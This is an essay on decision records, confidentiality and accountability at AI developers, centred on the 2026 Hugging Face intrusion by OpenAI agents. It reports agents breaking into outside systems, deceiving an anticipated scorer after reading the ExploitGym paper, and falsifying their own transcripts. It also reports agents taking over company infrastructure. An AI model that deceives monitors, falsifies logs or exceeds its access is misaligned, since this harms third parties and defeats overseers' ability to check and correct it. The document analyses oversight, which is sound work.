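Since January 2005, the public has been able to request records from British government bodies under the Freedom of Information Act. Tony Blair, whose government passed the Act, later called himself a fool for doing so. He and several former senior officials argued that people could no longer give frank advice in writing, because a journalist might get hold of it. This is usually called the chilling effect.

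Researchers have found less of a chilling effect from the UK's Freedom of Information Act than politicians have described. Robert Hazell, Ben Worthy and Mark Glover of University College London interviewed officials for their 2010 book on the Act's effect on central government, and found little evidence that the Act had made officials write less. Where records had become thinner, officials tended to blame other causes, such as email and Tony Blair's informal way of running meetings. A committee of MPs reviewed the Act in 2012 and could not conclude with certainty that it had caused a chilling effect.

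The evidence on both sides is weaker than it looks. Researchers can't count memos that nobody wrote, and officials who avoid writing things down have little reason to admit it in an interview. The former ministers who complained stood to benefit from less disclosure.

Chat messages have since provided more direct evidence. At the Covid-19 public inquiry, lawyers showed messages from 2020 in which a senior Scottish official reminded colleagues that people could obtain their chat under freedom-of-information law, and pointed out the button for clearing it. Nicola Sturgeon, Scotland's first minister at the time, had not kept her own WhatsApp messages. She told the inquiry that the government had recorded its decisions properly elsewhere. If so, the record still lacks some of the argument behind those decisions.

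Swank and colleagues also cite work by Alasdair Roberts on governments that responded to freedom-of-information laws by changing how they kept records, or by failing to create records at all. These laws mainly require officials to hand over records that already exist, so an official can comply by having none. Not having them is a breach only if a separate duty requires officials to create records.

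### When being accountable improves judgement

Psychologists can test in a laboratory what the Fed and Whitehall cases leave uncertain. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed several decades of experiments on people who expected to justify their judgements to someone, and found that accountability makes people think harder and more self-critically only under fairly narrow conditions. Before they form an opinion, people must learn that they will be accountable. They must not know what their audience wants to hear, and they must believe that it is well informed, cares about accuracy, is interested in how they reached the judgement, and has a legitimate reason to ask.

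The effect is different when those conditions change. People who know their audience's view tend to shift towards it, which saves them the work of thinking. Morton Thiokol's managers, for example, knew what NASA wanted on the night before the Challenger launch. People who commit themselves before learning that they are accountable tend to defend what they have already done. Some experiments also found that accountable people gave more weight to irrelevant details, apparently because they were trying to use all the information they had. A long form could lead a tired engineer to do the same.

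Lerner and Tetlock also distinguished process accountability, where a reviewer asks whether someone reached a decision in a sensible way, from outcome accountability, where the reviewer asks only whether it turned out well. Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw tested the difference in 1992 with students who had put money into a product that then did badly. Students who expected a reviewer to judge their method were less inclined to keep backing the failing choice than those who expected to be judged on results, who had a reason to hope for a recovery.

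Later evidence complicates this. Welton Chang, Tetlock and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability in a ten-month tournament. Forecasters accountable for outcomes were more accurate than those accountable for process, and the gap grew over time. Those accountable for process, however, shared more useful knowledge with others. Forecasters accountable for both were more accurate than the process group and shared more useful knowledge than the outcome group.

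Forecasters in a tournament get many results, so they can learn from them. Someone who approves dangerous tests may see one disaster in a career, or none, and a reckless approval will usually turn out fine. It is therefore better to judge a single safety decision by the process behind it than by its outcome. Outcomes can be useful in judging a team's record over hundreds of alerts, for example how often it wrongly called an alert harmless.

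The advice of 27 June 2026 that OpenAI's run did not need to be stopped looks terrible if a reviewer judges it by its outcome. A reviewer judging the process would ask what the on-call staff had checked, whether anyone had told them about the message board that another team saw in May, and whether they had time to find out. That reviewer might judge the staff quite favourably. Staff who expect those questions also have a reason to write down the answers at the time.

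### What carries over to AI companies

The psychological findings probably carry over best, since they concern how people reason in general, although most of the experiments used students with little to lose. The findings suggest writing the record before making the decision, for a reader whose preference the writer can't guess. At a frontier developer, an engineer writing for a vice-president usually knows that the reader wants the model out on time. An independent auditor would be a better reader, if they understand the work.

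The Fed's results carry over less well. FOMC members are public figures who speak in turn at scheduled meetings, and a five-year delay in publishing transcripts means little to an engineer who may have changed employers twice by then. The finding about newcomers still deserves serious attention. Junior AI staff also have reputations to build, in an industry with few large employers, and they are often the first to notice something odd. If a record that names them makes them ask half as many questions, the company could lose more than it gains from better-prepared memos. Protecting the names of people who object would reduce that risk.

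AI staff will almost certainly evade record-keeping as bankers do, because they use the same phones and apps. But while a banker can close a deal over WhatsApp without leaving a record in the bank's archive, a restarted test has to run on the AI company's computers, where an auditor can find it even if nobody recorded the decision to restart it.

That check fails for instructions that change nothing on the machines, such as refusing a request for more monitoring or telling a worried colleague to carry on. In these cases, the person asking can start the record. If an employee sends a safety question through a system that logs it, and the manager answers by phone or not at all, the entry stays open under the manager's name until someone fills it in. The manager can still answer evasively, but there is a record that they were asked.

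None of these studies took place inside an AI company, but a developer could run one fairly cheaply. It could introduce decision records in a randomly chosen half of its testing teams, and in the rest six months later. It would then compare how many written objections the two groups raised, how often they stopped a run, and how many restarts nobody could explain. Fewer objections in the recorded teams would suggest that the records discouraged people from objecting, though it could also mean that managers had begun to propose fewer reckless tests. Interviews by someone outside the company could help show which explanation was right.

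## Protecting secrets while keeping records

An AI company that writes down why it restarted a dangerous test creates a file that rivals, hackers and foreign intelligence services would like to read. Companies can object to record-keeping rules on grounds of confidentiality, which covers at least seven separate interests. Most of these are good reasons to keep a record from particular readers, but very few are reasons not to write it.

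### Seven reasons for secrecy

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't know it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. It stays protected when it is written down or shown to a regulator who has to keep it confidential. Trade secrecy is therefore a reason only against letting competitors or the public read the record. Charnock and colleagues say that even the share of computing power a developer gives to its internal models could reveal its research strategy, or warn competitors of a new training run well before release. They suggest publishing summary figures, and telling regulators first and the public after a delay.

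Security details include passwords, the design of monitoring systems and unfixed weaknesses. Anyone who might attack the company could use them to do harm, and that now includes its own AI models. METR found that the agents in the Hugging Face intrusion had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded, wrongly, that a scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. They then put great effort into deception to pass the check they expected. A developer should therefore keep descriptions of its monitoring where its agents can't read them. The need for secrecy often fades, since a weakness is much safer to describe once engineers have fixed it.

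Hazardous technical knowledge, such as a method for making a nerve agent, is the only kind of secret that a company has reason to leave unwritten. But a decision record rarely needs to include the method. A manager who approves a release after a chemical weapons test can record that the model usefully answered 4 of 20 questions, without copying the answers. If an investigator might need the answers later, the company can keep them in a more restricted file and put only that file's hash in the decision record.

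Classified work is harder to oversee because the law limits who may read about it. A company working for an intelligence agency can't send its records to an ordinary auditor. It can still keep written records, as American presidents do for covert actions, which they report secretly to Congress. But it is hard to find a suitable reader for them. If only the agency that ordered the work is cleared to see the records, no one independent can review them.

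The strongest reason to delete records is that they contain personal data. European data protection law generally allows organisations to keep personal data only as long as they need it, and gives people a right to ask for its erasure. The law makes exceptions for records that another law requires and for legal claims. These rules matter a great deal for transcripts of customers' conversations, but much less for decision records, where most of the personal data is the names of employees doing their jobs.

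Legal privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer about legal advice. In the United States it does not protect the underlying facts, so an engineer can't make an alert secret by telling the company's lawyer about it. A company can cite privilege as a reason to withhold a record, but not as a reason to avoid writing or keeping it. Most federal appeals courts that have considered the question hold that a company loses the privilege against everyone if it voluntarily shows a privileged memo to a regulator.

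Privilege is also easy to abuse. In 2022 the US Justice Department accused Google of training employees to add a lawyer to sensitive emails so they would look privileged. A developer can avoid most disputes over privilege by writing the decision record as an ordinary business document and putting any legal advice in a separate memo.

The seventh interest is keeping the identity of people who object confidential. Objectors need protection mainly from managers who control their pay, and from strangers online. The company can record each objection under a number and have someone outside the management line keep the objector's name. This may not work in a team of four, because colleagues will recognise whose argument it is.

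| Interest | A reason not to create the record? | A reason not to keep it? | Readers to exclude | Design response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | No | No | Competitors, the public | Confidential access for auditors; delayed summaries |
| Security details | No | Rarely | Possible attackers, most staff, AI agents | Restricted storage; wider access after repairs |
| Hazardous knowledge | Only for the method itself | Sometimes, for the method | Nearly everyone | Leave the method out, or store it separately |
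| Classified work | No | No | Anyone without clearance | A cleared reader outside the agency |
| Personal data | No, but a reason to record less | Yes, once the need has passed | Anyone without a need to see it | Shorter retention for customer transcripts |
| Legal privilege | No | No | Opponents in court, often regulators | Legal advice in a separate memo |
| Identity of objectors | No | No | Their managers, the public | Names held outside the management line |

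Embarrassment is not on the list, though it will often worry companies more than anything that is. Charnock and colleagues count damage to reputation among the risks of disclosure. They argue that private reports can limit it, but concede that nothing can stop a regulator from finding a company's practices worrying. Finding worrying practices is the regulator's job, so this is hardly a flaw in private reporting.

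One of their points about reputation deserves more sympathy. A company that must publish everything it learns about its own governance may avoid looking closely, so that it has nothing unpleasant to publish. They suggest that outside reviewers could agree to keep their findings confidential, which might get them franker answers, but the public would then have to trust the reviewer. Charnock and colleagues also acknowledge that outsiders can find it hard to verify a developer's report without access to its models and systems, so a confidential reviewer needs more than a polished summary.

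### When existence reveals something

One appealing rule would let a company hide a record's content but never its existence. An outsider who knows that record 214 exists can ask for it later or notice if it disappears. Iran–Contra investigators would have had an easier time if someone outside the White House had known that John Poindexter had a signed presidential finding in his safe.

Even the existence of a record can reveal confidential information. Suppose a developer publishes the number of decision records it writes each week, and the number rises from the usual 40 or so to 90. A competitor might reasonably guess that a release is close. A record titled "Approval to test the new model on military networks" would reveal much more.

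Denials can also leak information. In a February post on protecting confidential information, METR (2026) warns its staff against confirming that they don't have access to something, because this "reveals information by exclusion". If an evaluator denies testing four unreleased models but says "no comment" about a fifth, listeners can infer that it is testing the fifth. The CIA has dealt with this problem since the 1970s by refusing to confirm or deny that certain records exist. This protects the secret but leaves the person asking unable to tell whether there is anything to pursue.

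Companies can reduce most of these leaks without hiding the records completely. METR gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and its staff use the name even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it refers to. A developer could use codenames in the titles of its records and publish its counts quarterly, a few months late. It could also send its auditor the hourly hash even when nothing had happened, so that the timing would reveal nothing.

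For the remaining cases, the rule should change so that a company may sometimes hide a record's existence from the public, but at least one reader outside the company knows about every record. For classified work, that reader would need a security clearance.

### An archive worth stealing

The main security objection is that a central archive would collect a company's most sensitive decisions in one place, a problem codenames don't solve. A thief who copied the archive would learn which safeguards the company had switched off, which weaknesses it had decided to tolerate, who could approve a restart, and which employees were unhappy enough to object in writing. An attacker could combine these facts to work out where to break in and whom to bribe or impersonate, even if each fact might be of limited use alone. Without a duty to document, many of them would remain scattered across phone calls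 and people's memories, where they would be harder to steal all at once.

A Reuters report in November 2026 gave this objection more weight. According to Mediafax, a Romanian news agency that relayed the report, five people familiar with the matter said OpenAI staff had raised concerns, including with executives and the board, that access to internal documents was too broad. Much of the company's code was in one shared store, where employees could read technical details of projects unrelated to their own work. Some research documents were also available through GitHub and Slack. The sources were more worried because AI agents could now search such large collections quickly.

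OpenAI replied that it protects its most sensitive projects in separate systems with restricted access. It said the shared store contained neither all its critical information nor its model weights. A spokeswoman, Elana Widmann, said the company was among those that hackers target most heavily and that it invested substantially in protection. One source said that in August OpenAI moved about a quarter of the engineers responsible for its production systems to security work.

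The Reuters report also described a criminal case from October. Police arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi citizen, whom authorities accuse of putting an audio recorder in a conference room meant for company leaders. Court documents allege that he also used an internal AI tool to look for information about executives' travel to Saudi Arabia. Investigators say he had been in contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who had tried to recruit him for an AI project. These allegations don't establish that anyone stole a decision record.

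If the allegations are true, they support both sides of the argument. Critics of archives would fear the alleged search, because an insider with an AI tool could ask it a question instead of reading thousands of files. But the alleged recorder would have captured speech. If a company keeps its riskiest decisions oral to protect them, a spy could still record the conversation and may end up with a better account of it than the company has.

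OpenAI's own agents are another threat to an archive. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that, during the events around the Hugging Face intrusion, they gained access to a cluster of OpenAI's computers and obtained credentials that exposed some internal data to the public internet. An archive on the same network as the agents would not be safe from them, even if the company carefully limited which employees could read it.

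### What protection costs

The obvious precaution is to store decision records apart from the code and chat systems that most engineers use, and to give access to each record only to people who need it. METR protects its clients' secrets in a similar way, with six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers working on a model may know which developer made it.

Restrictions like these make staff more likely to miss what another team already knows, as may have happened at OpenAI before the June alert. An on-call engineer therefore needs an index of earlier incidents on the same system, with the name of someone to call, even if the full records stay restricted.

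A company can also log every time someone reads a record. This discourages snooping and helps investigators after a theft, but only if somebody checks the log. The log is itself sensitive. If executives could see that a safety researcher had opened the file on the July restart three times in a week, they would know who was asking questions, so someone outside the management line should hold the log.

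Redacted summaries let the public see part of a record. They take staff time to prepare, and the company usually decides what to remove. A reader can't tell whether a blacked-out paragraph contains a trade secret or a mistake. It helps to list the kinds of material that are missing, as Sato, a METR employee, did for METR's published evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5. The missing material included longer extracts from the model's reasoning and details of a checklist of assurances.

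It helps more if an outsider reads both the redacted and unredacted versions. In early 2026, Anthropic gave METR its unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) then discussed the public version's redactions in its own review.

The strongest protection against a company that might destroy its records is to keep a copy outside the company. But this gives attackers a second target, and the outside organization may be easier to breach. In an August post, METR (2026) described two security incidents it had that year. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models, and over three weeks they used credits worth about $600,000 before METR traced the theft. METR explained that it hadn't noticed sooner because it was used to heavy traffic and strange error messages, and because it wasn't paying for the credits and so didn't see a higher bill.

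In May, while other attackers were probing its systems, METR accidentally left open a route to unpublished data. The database was supposed to contain nothing sensitive, but some sensitive model output had ended up there. An independent security researcher found the flaw and reported it. METR believes no attacker reached the data. It has since hired a security lead and separated its public systems from its internal ones. METR takes security more seriously than most small organisations and still had this lapse, so a legislator shouldn't assume that an outside custodian will be safe by default.

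Encryption can reduce this risk. The company encrypts its records, gives the custodian the encrypted copy and splits the key among several parties. A method called secret sharing lets any two of three parties rebuild the key, while one party alone learns nothing useful.

A simplified version uses a straight line whose starting height is the key. Suppose the key is 5 and the line rises by 3 at each step. The company receives the height at step 1, which is 8. The auditor receives the height at step 2, which is 11, and the regulator the height at step 3, which is 14. Together, the auditor and regulator can work out that the line rises by 3 per step and follow it back to the start to find 5. The auditor alone cannot find the key, because a line from any starting height could pass through its one point. Real systems use much larger numbers and a form of arithmetic that hides the key completely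 from anyone with only one share.

With this arrangement, a thief who stole the file from the custodian couldn't read it. The company could not block an investigation by withholding its share, because the auditor and regulator could open the records together. They could also do so without a good reason, so the rules would have to specify when they may. If two parties lost their shares, nobody could ever read the records again. Assembling the key takes time, so the company would still need its own readable copy for emergencies.

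### METR's six days at OpenAI

The outside investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion involved many of these compromises. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August 2026. The original plan was for two days.

METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six concerned the agents: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid anything and whether they worked together. The seventh, added at OpenAI's request, was whether the design of ExploitGym had contributed. The formal period ran from 26 June to 13 July, although nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later.

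The on-call advice of 27 June therefore fell within the dates. But the agreement excluded everything beyond the seven questions, including how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked. None of the seven was about a decision by a person at OpenAI, so METR would have had no mandate to ask for a decision record for the July restart, even if a complete one existed.

The researchers could study the logs only on OpenAI's premises. They left the first visit without their half-written draft, which OpenAI sent them the next morning. These restrictions kept OpenAI's secrets on site but made checking harder. When the team later added a story about one agent pressing another to sacrifice itself, it had to reconstruct a message from fragments and could not check the wording against the transcript.

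OpenAI's first selection of transcripts was far from complete. It supplied about 80 at the start and about 200 more during the first visit. METR asked for a broader set, but OpenAI chose to continue without it because assembling the data would take substantial time. METR then worked out that its transcripts covered only a minority of the relevant activity, and OpenAI checked and estimated the share at roughly 30 per cent. For the third visit, OpenAI provided nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which METR already had, and coverage rose to just over 90 per cent. METR did not learn until that visit that agents had successfully falsified parts of their transcripts.

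OpenAI was still investigating and invited the team back twice, so there is no need to suspect bad faith. But an outsider who took the first batch as the whole record would have published a much less accurate account.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the public report, except the general scope and terms of METR's work. METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than a hundred verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, so METR paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model. METR warns that it may have rounded the numbers in one graph in a way it deliberately does not describe, presumably because a description would have revealed the figures.

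To help readers judge the effect of the redactions, METR stated on the report's first page that, except where noted otherwise, "OpenAI redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions." If OpenAI had removed something important and they had not agreed on how to describe the gap, METR could have used this statement to tell readers so.

This is a good device, and a rule on decision records could copy it. Readers can't see the missing text, but someone who has seen it vouches that the conclusions don't depend on it. However, METR can vouch only for what OpenAI removed from METR's draft, not for files it never received. METR also judged importance by its own conclusions on seven questions about agents, so a regulator who wanted to know who had approved the test might find something important in the same redactions.

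Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, told reporters that the investigation covered only a small part of what happened, and arguably not the most important part. According to The Indian Express, he was more concerned that the agents had taken over OpenAI's own infrastructure. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI employee, argued that outsiders already get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about their intellectual property.

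As part of its defence, METR admits that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that it knew it risked discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after the next incident. These concerns affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction. METR still stands by its conclusions, and it credits OpenAI with answering questions openly and supplying more data on request. It took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI called the collaboration an important precedent.

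The admission makes METR's report more credible, but it is also a reason not to rely on voluntary access, since inspectors without a legal right to enter may worry about being invited back.

### The November agreements

METR had earlier worked under tighter terms. For its October 2025 review of tests on gpt-oss, a model that OpenAI released for anyone to download, its nondisclosure agreement required OpenAI's approval of the published post (METR, 2025). OpenAI's newest agreements, signed on 16 November 2026 with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, have better terms in some respects.

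Mowshowitz reproduces Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. On paper, OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, but it may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and the reader's ability to assess them.

Under another of its terms, Apollo can't publish what it learns by talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal. Suppose an Apollo researcher asks who approved a risky test, and an engineer says a director approved it by phone. Apollo couldn't publish that answer on the engineer's word alone. A signed decision record would let Apollo establish the fact independently, so these terms make an oral decision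 easier for OpenAI to keep private than a written one.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI will choose which employees Apollo can speak to and can withhold material on grounds such as security or intellectual property. Transluce may use only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. Mother Jones discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but agrees that they fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September.

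When an assessor is trying to find out who was responsible for a decision, the choice of interviewees matters more than redaction. A company can let the assessor publish interviews in full and still avoid blame if the assessor never interviews the person who made the decision.

### The ChatGPT logs

METR's investigation was about who could read records, while the copyright litigation against OpenAI, in which The New York Times is a plaintiff, led to a dispute over keeping them. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve and set apart ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. According to the law firm Duane Morris, her order covered conversations that users had asked OpenAI to delete and data that privacy laws might have required it to erase.

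Wang reasoned that evidence might disappear before anyone knew whether it mattered. OpenAI asked her to reconsider or narrow the order, and a few days later she refused. She thought it was too early to decide whether the burden was proportionate or whether a sample would be biased, but she left OpenAI free to ask again.

The two sides negotiated a narrower arrangement, which the court approved on 9 October 2025. It ended the general duty to preserve new logs as of 26 September, about four and a half months after the order began. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, but the arrangement excluded requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI also had to keep preserving data for selected accounts, which an appendix identified by internet domain.

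Deletion can't be undone, so there was a case for preserving the logs first and arguing about them later. But the order reduced the privacy of millions of people who had no part in the lawsuit. A user who had deleted a conversation about an illness, for example, could no longer count on it disappearing. The order only required OpenAI to keep the logs and did not let the newspaper read them, but a stored conversation can leak, and a later order can require a company to produce it.

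A duty to keep decision records would involve far less customer data. Developers should store these records separately from customer conversations, so that a court can require the approvals for a dangerous test to be kept without also requiring those conversations to be kept. Duane Morris advises companies to build systems that can pause deletion by user, region or product. It would make sense to add internal safety decisions as a separate category.

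### Three dismissals

Confidentiality was also at issue when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, in early October 2026. According to Financial Express, the company said on 9 October that an internal investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had described in an open letter. The company also said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. KJZZ reported that OpenAI told NPR the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling of information went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group.

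The researchers' accounts differ from OpenAI's and from one another. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he had talked too much to outside safety organisations. He denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property. According to the open letter, he checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing material. Korbak, who had been the technical contact for METR's investigation, wrote that OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR. All three denied leaking information to the news site The Information.

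Wang wrote that OpenAI had given her access to an executive's email account for recruiting work, that she had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it, and that nobody did. She then opened a sensitive email by mistake, told the executive immediately and asked again for IT to remove the access.

An outsider can't tell who is right. OpenAI has a fair reason for not publishing an employment file, and the three have an obvious interest in presenting their conduct well. But parts of the dispute sound easy to check. Wang's requests to IT, if they exist, are dated and would show whether she had tried to give up the access. A log of who opened which email would confirm that she read the message, but if her account is true, an investigator who had only the log would get a misleading picture of her conduct.

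Korbak's and Balesni's cases depend more on what OpenAI had allowed them to share. The letter describes internal policies that the company developed as it went along during an unprecedented investigation. In those conditions, an employee may honestly believe that talking with METR is part of the job, while a manager honestly believes it breaks the rules. The three wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to work in ways that had been normal a week earlier. OpenAI replied that it encourages internal debate and remains committed to working with outside assessors.

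Written permission would have protected both sides. Before an investigation began, OpenAI could give its technical contact a dated page listing what the contact may discuss, what needs approval and who can approve it. The contact would log each exception when it was granted. If OpenAI later accused the contact of saying too much, an independent reader could compare the page with the messages without publishing either.

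## Whether records make developers accountable

A dated page of permissions would have helped Tomek Korbak only if the person comparing it with his messages could do something about the result. The same goes for a record of who restarted a dangerous test. Supporters of a recording duty want it to make people decide more carefully, and their argument needs five premises:

1. Individual instructions make a real difference to the risk.
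2. Companies now leave important instructions unrecorded, or can't find the record when somebody needs it.
3. A legal duty would produce records that are substantially true.
4. Someone independent would read the records and could act on them.
5. Knowing this, people would make better decisions.

Records would make it easier for investigators to work out what went wrong in an accident, even if nobody read them beforehand and nobody behaved any better because of them. That would be useful, but it is a smaller benefit than accountability.

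### Instructions and the traces they leave

A sceptic could say that the danger comes from powerful models and competition between companies, so one manager's instruction hardly matters. If somebody had refused to restart OpenAI's tests on 7 July 2026, somebody else might have restarted them on 9 July. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and Rosenbacke and colleagues, summarising a UN scientific panel's account, write that no human directed the individual steps.

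At OpenAI, agents were back on the public internet within about a day of the restart, and the break-in followed within a week. Waiting for better containment before restarting might well have prevented it. But other incidents look different. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and eventually found four incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems from a third party's test environment. If the cause of these incidents was a faulty set-up that nobody had ordered or approved, there was no instruction to record.

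The claim that important instructions go unrecorded has the weakest support of the five. Gaps in OpenAI's published account don't show that the records are missing, though an auditor can't use a message that no one can find among millions of others. Better evidence may come from American regulators, who are now demanding OpenAI's internal documents. If they find a dated approval for the July restart, with reasons, the case for a new record-keeping duty will be weaker.

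### True records that change nothing

The argument only needs records to be mostly right. But bankers moved their business to WhatsApp, and the CIA official's written reasons for destroying tapes omitted his main motive, which is evidence that records may fail even that standard. An auditor can, however, check much of a decision record against the company's computers, including when a run restarted, on which model and with what settings. The reasons are much harder to check. A duty would therefore probably produce reliable records of who decided what, but less reliable records of why. This conclusion relies on analogy with banks and government agencies, because nobody has tested it inside an AI company.

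Records can also be accurate but make no difference. In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described how organisations adopt procedures that make them look legitimate while the daily work carries on separately. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) mentions the credit-reporting company Equifax, which had documented its risks and incident-handling procedures. It still failed to patch known weaknesses, which attackers exploited in 2017. Similarly, an AI company could have a release form on which the same colleague writes two lines of criticism and the same vice-president replies "noted" before every launch.

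Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to publish how many decisions changed after someone challenged them. Suppose a developer reports 400 recorded decisions in a year, 60 challenges and no changes. Either all 60 critics were wrong or the developer ignored them, and an auditor should read some of the files to find out which. A manager could also inflate the number by proposing something absurd, waiting for the objection and withdrawing the proposal. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect companies to start gaming the proposed measures as soon as those measures matter.

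### Answers and consequences

Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, published a widely used definition of accountability in 2007. Under his definition, a person is accountable to a forum, such as a court or a parliamentary committee, if they must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the person may face consequences.

Rosenbacke and colleagues use Bovens's work to separate answerability, the obligation to explain, from accountability, which exists only when the explanation can have consequences. Suppose a director approves a restart and gives poor reasons. The director is only answerable if an outside reader can do no more than write "unconvincing" in a report, but is accountable if the reader can stop the run or the board can take away the director's power to approve restarts. The consequence need not be a punishment. Having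 an engineer fix a badly designed alert may do more good than disciplining whoever ignored it.

No suitable forum yet exists for holding AI developers accountable. A board can act, but it may want the model released on time. Outside evaluators are more independent, but they can only warn or publish. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose placing a supervisor inside each company, paid from a fund that all the companies contribute to. The supervisor's powers would escalate from asking questions to halting certain work. They model this on bank supervision, but acknowledge that it fell short with Credit Suisse. Switzerland's financial regulator had worried about the bank for years and used many of its powers, but it never used the strongest one before the bank collapsed in 2023. The claim that an independent reader of AI developers' records would act therefore rests entirely on analogy.

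### What official inquiries have obtained

The inquiries since September 2026 show how much outsiders can learn from AI companies today. In a letter of 9 September, Senator Josh Hawley asked OpenAI 16 questions and requested records of its policies, procedures and handling of rogue AI activity, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (2026) notes that the letter was not a subpoena. OpenAI could therefore choose how much to answer.

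OpenAI replied publicly that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report, according to Boston 25 News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*. House Democrats, who had sent their own 23 questions in August, got a similar answer. OpenAI pointed them to a conference talk, a blog post and published reports, according to the Office of Rep. Casar. If OpenAI gave Hawley anything more by his 1 October deadline, neither side appears to have made it public.

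The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection law, can compel companies to provide information. In mid-October it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The subpoenas, each more than 50 pages long, demanded internal records on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy (The News International, *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*). The FTC also intends to question senior executives under oath. California's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI as well, and the company said it looked forward to providing information (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*).

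Neither office appears to have announced what it received, which is normal during an investigation. This kind of FTC subpoena can require written answers as well as documents, so the FTC could ask OpenAI who approved the July restart. But it may never ask, because its investigation is about harm to consumers.

The Australian parliament obtained the fullest record, but it came from the government's files, not OpenAI's. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. On 23 November, at a senator's request, a minister gave parliament almost 100 pages of officials' emails and text messages about the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* used these messages to reconstruct the government's response, in places to the minute.

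OpenAI's security team had documented the breach internally by 12 August. It told the government on 10 September, in an email to a public address for security tips, and nobody there noticed the email for almost 36 hours. The papers identify the security chief who briefed the minister's advisers and record when the agency took the portal offline. They also record that the security chief planned to ask OpenAI not to publicise the breach without the government's agreement.

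Parliament's evidence about OpenAI's four weeks of silence between 12 August and 10 September is mainly spoken testimony. Sam Altman declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), and sent Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer. Kwon apologised at a hearing on 6 October. He said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reported his reply when asked why the company had not gone straight to ministers: "I think people were thinking about this as a technical situation".

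Both explanations are plausible. But Kwon did not say who these people were, and his "I think" suggests he was inferring their reasons. Australians can read what their officials wrote to one another that week, but must rely on an executive's later account of OpenAI's decision to wait. Kwon also agreed that the government might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI hadn't sent the email.

### Following a release back to an objection

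An internal auditor could examine the records much earlier than a senator could. Internal audit is a department that checks whether a company's controls work and reports directly to the board, so that the managers it checks can't suppress its findings. Banks and listed companies usually have one. Gomez and colleagues describe how a frontier developer could set up its own, and list the evidence its auditors would need, with a test for each item. The test for the minutes of the board and its risk committee is whether the company deployed anything despite documented, unresolved safety concerns.

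Suppose an auditor picks a model that a company released in March. The risk committee's February minutes mention a researcher who doubted the result of a hacking test because the testers had given the model too little time. Later minutes don't mention this again. In the decision record for the release, a director wrote that all testing issues were closed, but the test files show that nobody repeated the test. In an interview, the researcher tells the auditor that he gave up after his manager told him the launch date was fixed.

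The auditor also compares the hash of the model the testers examined with the hash of the model the company released, in case engineers changed it in between. In the final report, the auditor rates the problem's risk, recommends a repair, and states who must make it and by when.

This investigation depends on the February minutes. If the secretary had left out the researcher's doubt, the release would have appeared to raise no concerns. Auditors can reduce this problem by also sampling objections from chat messages or a reporting system and checking what happened to each one. That works only if the messages survive. In a sample finding that Gomez and colleagues invented to illustrate an audit report, the company had deleted key data on its normal schedule before anyone investigated.

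The auditor is still an employee, so outsiders may see the arrangement as the company judging itself. Gomez and colleagues prefer an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists for particular jobs. This adds expertise and some independence without sending the most sensitive material outside the company, but the board still has to care about the findings.

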